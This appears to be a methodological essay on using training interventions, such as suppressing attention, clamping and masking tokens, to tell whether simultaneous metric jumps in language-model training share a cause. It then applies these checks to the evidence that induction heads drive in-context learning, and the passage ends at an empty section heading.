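The Bayes factor ranges from about 4 in the top right corner to about 290 in the bottom left. The expected shift matters more than the mean correlation over these ranges, because the evidence grows with the square of the shift. The researcher can estimate the shift from runs where other evidence, such as a direct analysis of the network's mechanism, shows that the change took place. If there are no such runs, they should publish the whole table and the observed jumps, so that readers can apply their own assumptions.

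## Separating metrics by intervening on training

Suppose the attention score and the accuracy on a grammar test jump together in every run, and the link is specific to each run. The attention pattern may have produced the grammatical ability, the ability may have produced the pattern, or something else may have produced both. All three explanations can give the same correlation, so training more seeds won't decide between them. The order of the jumps is weak evidence, because two metrics can respond to the same change at different speeds.

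A researcher can learn more by training the network again while preventing the change that one metric measures, then checking whether the other metric still jumps. Switching off attention heads in the finished network takes much less compute, but Barez and colleagues point out that it only shows that the final network needs those heads, not that the ability developed because they formed. Chen and colleagues add that a structure can be useful early in training and later become vestigial, yet be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

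### What each outcome implies

Call the two metrics A and B, and suppose the researcher suppresses the mechanism that A measures throughout training.

| B's jump | What it implies about causes | What it implies for counting confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | B's jump needs A's mechanism, or something else that the intervention disrupted | The two jumps are links in one causal chain and count as one confirmation |
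| Comes later | A's mechanism speeds B up but isn't essential, or the intervention slowed all learning | The jumps are at least partly one chain, unless everything else came later too |
| Is unaffected | B's jump doesn't need A's mechanism | The jumps are separable, but they may still have a shared cause |

If B vanishes, this supports the claim that A's mechanism produces B, but it doesn't turn the two jumps into separate confirmations. Suppose that attention to grammatical neighbours rises with probability 0.9 if the structural change happens and 0.1 under the rival explanation. Whenever it rises, for whatever reason, grammar accuracy jumps with probability 0.95. The Bayes factor for both jumps is then

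$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95} = 9$$

The attention score alone would also give 9. The 0.95 cancels, so a looser link between attention and grammar would give the same result.

If B still appears when the researcher suppresses A's mechanism, that mechanism might still cause B in normal training, with another mechanism producing B only when the first is suppressed. If B really doesn't depend on A, the next step is to suppress B's mechanism and look at A. If A disappears, B's mechanism was producing it. If each jump still occurs when the other is suppressed, a shared cause becomes the leading explanation.

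This second test isn't always possible. The loss and the output divergence have no mechanism of their own, so a researcher can't stop the loss from falling without also stopping what the network is learning. Most interventions act on attention, activations or training data, and researchers measure the loss as one of the outcomes.

### Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on BERT. They trained 12-layer networks on books and Wikipedia, with three seeds per condition, and analysed the first 300,000 steps.

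In normal training, the attention score levelled off after its spike between steps 20,000 and 30,000, while the loss kept falling and grammar accuracy began to rise sharply. The grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The network is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced both accuracy measures with continuous ones, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause them.

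To intervene, they added a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{hidden words}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(i,j)$$

The sum covers pairs of words with a direct grammatical relation. For each pair, $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight from $i$ to $j$ in any head, plus the largest from $j$ to $i$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

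| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppression throughout training removed both the spike in the attention score and the later jump in grammar accuracy. These networks still reached 67% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they learned some grammar by other means, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The seven-point difference in accuracy is also uncertain, with standard errors of two and three points.

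Suppressing this attention pattern made the sharp break in the loss come earlier than in normal training, near step 6,000, so the break doesn't require the pattern. Chen and colleagues think the suppressed networks learned a competing strategy that relies on distant words, because predictions from the longest stretches of context improved first, followed by predictions from shorter ones. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar mix of competition and cooperation between strategies in small transformers, where changing one property of the data preserved an ability that otherwise faded.

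Promotion separated the loss from grammar in another way, producing networks with the same grammar accuracy as normal ones but a loss 0.62 nats higher. In normal training the two metrics improve within a few thousand steps of each other, so the curves alone would not show that the loss can be this much higher at the same grammar accuracy.

The best causal evidence comes from varying when the suppression ended. After a brief suppression, the attention score spiked earlier and higher than in normal training. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the spike until it disappeared. Chen and colleagues report that grammar accuracy consistently jumped after the attention score did, even when they moved the spike to different points in training. A general slowdown could explain one delayed jump, but it less easily explains why the jump in grammar accuracy follows the spike both when the spike comes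 earlier and when it comes later.

The penalty may have suppressed more than attention between grammatical neighbours. These words are often close together in a sentence, and in the suppressed networks the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Losing attention to nearby words in general might have harmed grammar. A useful control would penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words that are equally far apart. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something closely associated with their attention pattern instead of the pattern itself.

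### No correlation between seeds

The result of the suppression experiment is compatible with the lack of correlation between the attention score and grammar accuracy across 25 publicly released BERT networks, although the two findings seem to contradict each other.

All 25 networks had finished training, and presumably all of them had the attention pattern. The correlation therefore only compares networks with slightly more of it to networks with slightly less. Suppose that during training the attention score rises by 30 points and this raises grammar accuracy by 20, or two thirds of a point for each point of attention. If the finished networks differ in attention with a standard deviation of 1 point, and in grammar by a further 2 points for unrelated reasons, the expected correlation is

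$$\frac{0.67}{\sqrt{0.67^2 + 2^2}} = 0.32$$

A test on 25 networks would miss a correlation of this size about two thirds of the time, even though attention causes the entire jump in this example.

The effect may also have a threshold. In the networks with promoted attention, grammar accuracy jumped before the attention score had levelled off, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the score only has to reach a certain level. If so, differences in attention among networks above that level would not affect grammar accuracy, and the expected correlation between the two would be zero.

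*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) concludes from the same comparison that the strength of the attention pattern doesn't explain the networks' eventual grammatical ability. This is compatible with the suppression result, which concerns whether the pattern forms at all. But strength could still have a weak effect. Chen and colleagues report $R^2$ values of −317 for grammar and −2,821 for the loss, which don't help to rule this out, because an ordinary line fitted to the same data has an $R^2$ between 0 and 1.

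The comparison also did not test whether the jumps coincide. Only five of the 25 runs had intermediate checkpoints, and these were too far apart to show when the attention spike occurred. Even with onset times from many runs, a correlation can miss a curved relationship. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the final loss is related to when one kind of attention head emerges, but does not consistently rise or fall with it.

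### Clamping parts of a network

Another kind of intervention supplies a mechanism from the start instead of suppressing it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) uses clamping, which holds chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. Singh and colleagues studied how these heads form in a two-layer transformer. Each training example showed two labelled images and then repeated one, and the network had to give its label. The labels were random in each example, so the network couldn't memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. Then the loss fell sharply, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and the induction heads appeared.

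The network has to learn three things. The first layer has to attach each image to the label after it, the second layer has to match the repeated image to the right label, and it then has to copy that label to the output. Singh and colleagues clamped these parts in different combinations, using a network with a single active head in its second layer:

| Clamped part | Loss curve while the rest learned |
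|---|---|
| None | Jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Smooth, with no jump |

A simple model shows why parts that learn smoothly by themselves can jump together. Suppose the network's output is the product of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Under gradient flow,

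$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

and the other two numbers follow the same rule. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of 0.01. When they reach 0.5, each grows at a rate of 0.22, which is 22 times as fast. But if $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the rate is $1-a$, so $a$ learns fastest at the start and never jumps.

In normal training, a researcher with one metric for each part would see three simultaneous jumps, all produced by a single interaction. Singh and colleagues confirmed this problem in their transformer. They made the first layer and the matching perfect in each checkpoint from normal training, then measured the loss. This should isolate copying, but the loss still jumped. When they instead clamped the same parts during training, copying improved smoothly. The jump came from the parts copying had interacted with, and no analysis of the normal checkpoints could have removed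 their influence.

The opposite experiment disabled all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. Whichever head remained, the network eventually solved the task, but the jump came later. Removing heads after training would have given a very different impression. Removing the strongest head from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about one point, because the other heads compensated, and removing any other single head had almost no effect.

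### Changing the length of a plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) extends this approach to another task, in which a one-layer transformer learns to add neighbouring numbers in a list and keep the remainder after division by 17. During the plateau, the network's outputs were highly repetitive, and its activations for different positions pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). Repetition and similarity both fell as the network improved. The share of attention on the correct positions rose more gradually, starting before the loss dropped.

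Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant from a chosen training step onwards. Multiplying by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau, the repetition and the high similarity. These three metrics therefore depend at least partly on the same process, the learning of attention, and shouldn't count as three independent confirmations of a reorganisation.

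When Gopalani and Hu fixed the attention weights and input embeddings at their final values from an earlier run and retrained the rest of the network from scratch, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead fixed the embeddings or the layers that process each position separately. So the plateau didn't disappear merely because the network had less to learn.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar intervention on two other artificial tasks. In some settings, the unmodified network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the network with guided attention finished learning in under 1,000. Learning was no longer abrupt in any of the guided runs. Like the original experiment, this intervention requires knowing the correct attention pattern in advance, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

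### Removing a jump but not the ability

In language models, researchers can suppress a mechanism by changing which tokens count towards the loss. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model this way. Whenever a pair of tokens had appeared earlier in the text, they left the prediction of the second token out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the incentive to learn copying.

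They then compared the ability to repeat a random sequence, which requires copying, with the ability to infer a task from five examples when the answer isn't in the text, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries and their capitals. Accuracy on the copying task was 66% lower at the end of training than in a normal model, and the sudden drop in the loss disappeared. Yet the ability to infer tasks appeared at about the same time as in the normal model. When none of the examples contained the answer, its final accuracy averaged 22.1% over 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the normal model.

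This is an example where B is unaffected. In normal training, the model gets better at both copying and inferring tasks from examples around the time the loss falls steeply, but only copying and the fall in the loss depend strongly on the suppressed mechanism. The model's advantage on late words over early ones also followed copying. It jumped in the normal model and got worse in the modified one, even though the modified model could still infer tasks from examples.

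Şahin and colleagues also checked whether the number of ignored tokens could explain the result. They trained another model that ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model with selective masking.

Despite the suppression, one attention head still developed a strong tendency to match repeated tokens, compared with 12 in the normal model, so a small amount of the mechanism might be enough for the second ability. The main comparison used only one seed, but two more seeds and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

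### Moving the shared causes

Changing the length of warm-up, as suggested earlier, applies the same method to a cause outside the network. The early loss break in the suppressed BERT networks is a good candidate for this test, because it happened near step 6,000 and the learning rate was still rising until step 10,000. Suppose a researcher doubles the warm-up to 20,000 steps, and the learning rate rises in a straight line to the same maximum. Three simple explanations predict different results:

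| What determines the break | Predicted step |
|---|---|
| Amount of text seen | 6,000 |
| Sum of the learning rates so far | About 8,500 |
| Current learning rate | 12,000 |

During warm-up, the sum grows with the square of the step, so doubling the warm-up multiplies the required step by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives the middle prediction. About 15,000 steps of training with the longer warm-up would be enough to distinguish the three predictions.

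Chen and colleagues also considered whether the later jumps appeared because unusually large steps had squeezed gradual learning into a short period. They replotted the metrics against the size of the weights, the distance from the initial weights and the total distance travelled. The jumps remained, which counts against this explanation. But replotting is weaker evidence than changing the step size, and they had to estimate the distance travelled from the saved checkpoints.

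Holding the learning rate constant is a more direct test. Singh et al. and Gopalani and Hu both did this and still saw a jump, so neither learning-rate warm-up nor learning-rate decay is necessary for a jump in small transformers. Gopalani and Hu also used no weight decay and drew new examples at every step. For a large language model, a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint before the jump and keep the learning rate at its value there. If the loss no longer jumps but the attention score still does, the schedule caused at least part of the agreement between the two metrics.

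To test the effect of data order, the researcher can swap the text from the steps around the jump with text from several thousand steps later. If the jumps move with the text, something in it triggered them. Changing the content of the data can be even more informative. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, adding image classes delayed the jump by making matching harder to learn, and adding labels delayed it by making copying harder. According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a small language model by giving some tokens more weight.

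If an intervention shifts all the jumps together, it controls their timing but isn't necessarily a rival explanation for them. A longer warm-up, for example, might delay a genuine structural change, and the metrics would then jump later too. The result is easier to interpret if the jumps separate, because two metrics that jump together under one schedule and 5,000 steps apart under another probably don't measure the same event.

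### Side effects and cost

An intervention nearly always changes more than the researcher intended. Singh and colleagues first clamped the first layer by copying its weights from a trained network. Learning was much faster if those weights came from a run with the same seed, because the second layer depends on the format of the first layer's output, so they clamped activations instead. Even then, forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous item slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

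*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an experiment that mixes the activations of different training examples. One version controls the size of the weights, but the mixing may still change the gradients or the training algorithm's running averages. The paper therefore calls its evidence "interventional" rather than "causal".

Suppressing a mechanism only partly can hide how much a metric depends on it. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* found that models' predictions match human reading times best around the time of a sudden change in training, and less well afterwards. Penalising grammatical attention and copying only partly prevented this decline. The two mechanisms may explain only part of it, or the penalty may have left enough of them intact to cause the rest. Using several penalty strengths would help,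 because if metrics A and B are closely linked, B should shrink steadily as A's mechanism gets weaker.

A sham intervention, such as the random masking of Şahin and colleagues, is the best general protection against side effects. It should disturb training about as much as the real intervention without targeting A's mechanism. The researcher should also track a few metrics that the intervention isn't supposed to affect. If these also get worse, the disappearance of B is weak evidence of a causal chain.

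Interventions take a lot of compute because each condition needs its own training runs. With three seeds per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so a permutation test can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, even if the groups don't overlap. Four seeds per condition would lower this limit to 1/70, or about 0.014.

Singh and colleagues' experiments took minutes on a laptop. Clamping takes about three times as much computation per iteration as measuring a metric on existing checkpoints, although clamped networks need fewer iterations to learn. Şahin and colleagues trained each of their main models on 41.7 billion tokens, and they stopped the random-masking run after a quarter of the usual steps to save computation. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one run of a model with 70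 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 2,300 times as much as one of their main runs.

Researchers can use less compute by starting the intervention from a checkpoint shortly before the jump and stopping soon after it. This works if the mechanism forms near the jump, but the clamping experiments suggest that important parts may already have begun to form during the plateau. Short runs also miss later effects. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of suppressing attention for 3,000 steps was no longer significant after longer training.

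Another option, which takes less compute, is to exchange parts between existing checkpoints. To study a period in which a language model performs below chance, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) moves weights learned later into an earlier checkpoint and tests whether they improve it. Şahin and colleagues similarly inserted the output of an early layer from step 5,000 into an untrained network. Among the later heads, which were still untrained, the highest score for matching repeated tokens rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Such exchanges can show that one part is enough to change another metric, but not whether training would have produced that change in some other way without it.

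## Applying the checks to the evidence for induction heads

The best-known argument based on metrics that jump together concerns induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. In the smallest models, this takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token, and the induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find tokens that came right after an earlier copy of the current one.

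Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might produce most of a language model's in-context learning, by which they mean its ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones. They trained 34 transformers once each. The small ones had one to six layers. Some of these used only attention, and others also had MLPs, which process each position separately. The large ones had between 13 million and 13 billion weights.

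In the models with more than one layer, four measurements changed together early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens:

- The in-context learning score, which is the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th, rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4.
- The prefix-matching score of some heads rose sharply. It measures how much attention a head gives to the token that an induction head should copy, on random sequences that repeat.
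- The loss fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in its curve.
- The trajectory of per-token losses turned. To plot it, the researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and projected these lists onto the two directions in which they varied most.

This agreement is one of six arguments in the paper. Olsson and colleagues rated how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it. A single rating in the table applies to both claims.

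| Argument | What the researchers did | Small, attention only | Small with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Tracked the four measurements during training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Architecture change | Made induction heads easier to form | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Removed heads from saved checkpoints | Strong | Strong for some, medium for most | Not done |
| Examples | Found induction heads that also translate or match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
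| Reverse engineering | Worked out from the weights how induction heads operate | Strong for some, weak for most | Strong for some | Medium for some |
| Extrapolation | Compared the results for small and large models | – | – | Analogy |

### Rivals to a reorganisation and rivals to its cause

The paper makes two claims, and each needs its own set of alternative explanations. One claim is that the network reorganised itself during this window. The alternatives are unrelated jumps, a change in the training schedule, an unusual stretch of training text, and measurements too coarse to separate different events.

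The other claim is that induction heads produced the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest the main alternative explanation, which is that the model may have learned at this point to combine attention heads from different layers, and induction heads may have been only one of several mechanisms that this made possible. In that case the network would still have reorganised itself and the four measurements would still change together, so more curves of the same kind couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

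### Three measurements from one set of losses

The loss curve, the in-context learning score and the trajectory all come from per-token losses. The loss curve is their average over all positions, the score is the difference between the losses at two positions, and the trajectory summarises 10,000 per-token losses.

The average loss and the difference score are especially closely linked here because the small models read 8,192 tokens at a time, and 94% of these come after the 500th. Suppose the loss at token 50 stays the same, while the loss at token 500 and every later token falls by 0.25 nats, about the observed change in the score. If the loss curve covers the full context, the average loss must fall by at least 0.23 nats.

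The trajectory is also linked to the score. It would be straight if the losses on all tokens fell in fixed proportions. When the loss on late tokens starts to fall faster than the loss on early ones, the proportions change and the trajectory has to bend, although the bend might not be visible in two dimensions.

The three measurements are linked but not interchangeable. After the window, the score stayed at about 0.4 nats while the loss kept falling, and the score was roughly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so the subtraction removed it. The score can even rise when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues report that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase it. Their explanation is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that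 in-context learning can help predict.

The prefix-matching score has no such link to the loss. It comes from attention weights, and a head could attend to the right token without affecting the output. The score is therefore the only one of the four measurements that tests the others with different data.

The probability of a coincidence depends on how many of the measurements are independent. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the paper's technical details place the window for these models at 1 to 3 billion, earlier than the general figure. An unrelated jump that was equally likely at any point in training would fall in that window 20% of the time. The jump in the in-context learning score is certain to fall there, because the researchers used the slope of that score to choose the window. If the other three measurements were independent, they would all fall there by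 chance with probability 0.2³, or 1 in 125. If the loss and the trajectory follow the in-context learning score, only the prefix-matching score is an independent test, and the probability in any one model is 1 in 5.

The Gaussian formula gives a similar result. Suppose that the three loss-based measurements have correlations of 0.9 with each other under the rival explanation, and that the structural change should move all four measurements by the same number of standard deviations. If the prefix-matching score is uncorrelated with the other three, the four jumps provide as much evidence as 2.1 independent jumps. If it has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them, the equivalent number is 1.4. These correlations are guesses. Estimating them would require measuring how the four measurements fluctuate together during periods of training without abrupt changes.

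### Warm-up, data order and sparse checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues write that the window, from 1 to 3 billion tokens, doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. This is less clear for the small models, because their learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, according to the paper's technical details. Weight decay fell at about 5 billion tokens, after the window. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step increased at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, so this change could also have overlapped with the window.

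Data order is another possible shared cause, because all models with the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. An unusual stretch of text could have triggered the jumps in all of them at once. The 34 runs make it very unlikely that the jumps are unrelated, but they don't rule out a cause that all the runs share.

The one-layer models are a good control for both problems because they had the same schedule and text as the other small models. None of the four changes appeared in them, so neither the end of warm-up nor a stretch of text is enough to produce the changes, though either could still have triggered them in models able to form induction heads. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same changes, so no particular passage was necessary.

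Time resolution is a bigger problem for the large models. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps. They had 14 or 15 for each large model, most at twice the step count of the one before. In the four large models with a constant number of tokens per step, the checkpoints near the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one fell inside it. Events 2 billion tokens apart could look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that agreement at only 15 points in time is weaker evidence.

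Variation between runs can't settle the question either. It might have if the researchers had trained each model with several seeds, but they trained each one only once. The jumps also came at about the same time in most of the models, so pairing the score from one model with the attention heads of another would give almost the same agreement.

### What the interventions add

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the first layer, a key contains no information about the token before it, which is why an induction head needs help from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the previous one:

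$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this "smeared key", even a one-layer model can form induction heads. The one-layer model then went through the change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

The comparison models had the same training set-up, so this is the paper's best evidence against an outside cause. If the end of warm-up had determined the timing, the two-layer model couldn't have changed earlier. In-context learning also improved sharply in the one-layer model, which can't combine heads from different layers. This counts against the rival explanation that the improvement comes from combining layers, although other combinations of heads may add to it in deeper models. Smeared keys would also help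 any other mechanism that uses the identity of the preceding token.

The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed heads from the small models and measured the effect on the in-context learning score. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. This is good evidence that the heads are more than a by-product of the change. In models with MLPs, the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret, because in-context learning can also come from interactions between MLPs and attention. Ablation can also understate a head's importance when another head does the same job.

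There were a few exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the whole change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. The researchers couldn't explain either case.

The ablations strengthen the claim about induction heads but leave fewer independent pieces of evidence that the network reorganised. If the heads cause the improvement in the in-context learning score, then that score, the prefix-matching score and the loss bump are part of the same causal chain and count as one piece of evidence.

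### A count for each size of model

The groups of results exclude different rivals:

| Evidence | Computed from | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss bump, in-context learning score and trajectory | Per-token losses | Very little by itself | Schedule, text, other mechanisms |
| Prefix-matching score | Attention weights | An artefact of the loss measurements | Schedule, text, other mechanisms |
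| Architecture change | New training runs | Schedule or text as the sole cause of the timing | Other uses of the previous token |
| Ablation | Checkpoints with heads removed | Induction heads as a mere by-product | Heads that compensate, effects through MLPs |
| Other sizes and datasets | Further training runs | Unrelated jumps, one particular text | Causes that all runs share |

It is reasonable to count a line of evidence separately only if it excludes a rival explanation that the other lines do not. By this rule, three lines of evidence support the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models: the agreement between losses and attention, the architecture change, and the ablations. The same three exist for small models with MLPs, but the ablations there are less conclusive. For large models, the only evidence is the agreement between losses and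 attention, which has poor time resolution.

This count treats the three loss-based measurements as one line of evidence, and further runs as repetitions that make a line more reliable without adding a new one. It leaves out the examples and the extrapolation. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their largest model that translates between English, French and German, but such a head could easily exist even if other heads produced most of the in-context learning. Similar curves in small and large models are also likely if additional mechanisms form in the large ones at the same time as induction heads, a possibility the researchers raise.

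Reverse engineering is harder to classify because it shows how an induction head works and that the head must help on repeated text, but usually not how much of the total improvement the head accounts for. In a two-layer attention-only model, the researchers could see no alternative mechanism, so someone who trusts that analysis could count four lines of evidence for that model.

All three lines of evidence from small models depend on the in-context learning score, so all three would be weaker if the score measured in-context learning poorly. The researchers tried other token positions in the formula for their large models, and the scores still varied little between models. But that check doesn't show that the score captures every kind of in-context learning.

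### Six confirmations on a framework page

*Case Study*, a web page that assesses the evidence for induction heads against validity criteria, gives a higher count: "Six independent predictions, six independent confirmations." The page names no author, so only the reasons it gives can support the claim. Its six predictions are that induction heads copy the attended token, attend to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, work with a previous-token head, drive in-context learning on repeated text, emerge suddenly, and appear across model families.

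Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the right token and copies it. Results showing that some heads do both therefore show that induction heads exist, but confirm nothing further about them. Their reliance on an earlier head follows largely from the architecture, because a standard head otherwise has no information about what preceded the token it attends to. The earlier head doesn't have to be a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their position.

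Finding induction heads in other model families repeats the same tests on new models, which leaves three separate results: the heads exist, removing them damages in-context learning, and they form in a sudden transition. The page also describes the transition as replicated across independent training runs, but the runs in the 2022 paper mostly used the same training text in the same order. The page's list of criteria marks control of confounding causes as "Not directly tested".

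### Induction heads and first-token attention

Later work lets us check some of the assumptions behind the count of three and one. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked attention heads in three models with about a billion active weights: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its 7 billion weights for each token. The paper is a single-author preprint from June 2026 and has some inconsistencies. For example, it describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine, nine and eight.

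In trained language models, many heads attend strongly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xu measured when this pattern became common and when induction heads formed, using attention on 2,000 random sequences. The table gives the first checkpoint that reached each milestone, in billions of training tokens:

| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads attend to the first token | 50% of heads attend to the first token |
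|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 | 264 |
| OLMoE | 20 | 41 | 419 |

Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on the same dataset, DCLM. In OLMo, it took 11 times as many tokens for half of all heads to attend to the first token as it took for induction heads to form. In OLMoE, it took 21 times as many. The gap is smaller with a lower threshold. In OLMoE, 10% of heads attended to the first token by 41 billion tokens, only twice as many as the induction heads took to form. However, the first public checkpoint of OLMoE is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier.

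In OLMo, the share of heads attending to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between two adjacent checkpoints in Xu's selection. The checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the rise could have been sudden or spread over the whole interval. In the other two models, the share rose gradually. Each of the three results comes from a single run.

This doesn't change the count for the 2022 paper, because the prefix-matching score specifically measures the induction pattern. But a researcher who added first-token attention as a fifth confirmation would be mixing two events, since a jump in an attention score is evidence that induction heads formed only if the score measures the induction pattern.

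Xu's results on which heads perform induction affect the count more. Of the induction heads present at formation or at the end of training, the fraction present at both times was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the fraction was a third because one head formed first and remained, and two more formed later. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong heads lost the induction pattern. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE initially attended to the token to be copied at more than 150 times the baseline, but by the end of training at no more than three times the baseline.

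Removing Pythia's former induction heads from the final model had no clear effect, but removing OLMoE's lowered its accuracy on repeated sequences by 4 percentage points. Xu attributes the drop to heads that had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, a step that induction also needs. Accuracy on this test was only about 4–5% at the end of training, so these effects are hard to measure precisely.

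The turnover weakens any argument that connects the early jump to induction heads in a finished model, such as the translation example from the model with 13 billion weights. The head that translates in the finished model may not have been an induction head during the window. The ablations in small models don't have this problem, because the researchers repeated them throughout training. The count therefore stays at three for small models, and the turnover gives a better reason to exclude the examples from the count for large ones.

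### What determines the timing

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, reports experiments on when induction heads form. Most of the networks had two layers and 50 million weights. The researchers varied the batch size $B$, meaning the number of texts in each training step, and the context size $C$, meaning the number of tokens in each text. They found that induction heads start to form after about

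$$\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, but the network sees 55% more tokens before the heads form. Model size had no significant effect, and the formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. Six of the settings had three seeds each, and the timing varied little between them.

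This makes the agreement between models of different sizes in the 2022 paper weaker evidence. Those models all had a context length of 8,192 tokens and, for the first 2 billion tokens, the same number of tokens per step, so they should form induction heads at about the same time whatever their size. Each model could still have failed to show the four changes, but their shared timing reflects the common training set-up and doesn't count as separate confirmation from each run.

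The formula doesn't fit the 2022 models well. For a batch of about 128 texts of 8,192 tokens each, it gives 360 steps, or 0.37 billion tokens, while Olsson and colleagues place the change in small models at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the difference could arise because one figure measures the start of the change and the other the whole window. The context is also four times as long as the longest in the main experiments. Warm-up is another possible reason, since the learning rate would have reached only a quarter of its maximum after 360 steps. The end of warm-up can't be the sole cause of the change, but a slow warm-up may well have delayed it.

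The same experiments included a behavioural test, which measured how often a model correctly continued a repeated random sequence. Accuracy on this test jumped slightly later than the prefix-matching score, while the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as that score. Accuracy changes only when the correct token becomes the most probable one, so the delay doesn't have to mean a separate event. The test and the prefix-matching score also use the same kind of repeated sequence, and working induction heads should produce good accuracy, so adding the test to the list doesn't add a separate line of evidence.

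A further experiment suggests a way to add another line of evidence. Researchers trained 60 networks on artificial text, varying how often tokens repeated and how reliably the same token followed each repeat. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. Researchers could train networks just above and just below this threshold on the same schedule, then compare their loss bumps and in-context learning scores. Less reliable repetition also leaves less to learn from context, so the two groups would need to differ by more than this effect alone predicts.

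### A second line for larger models

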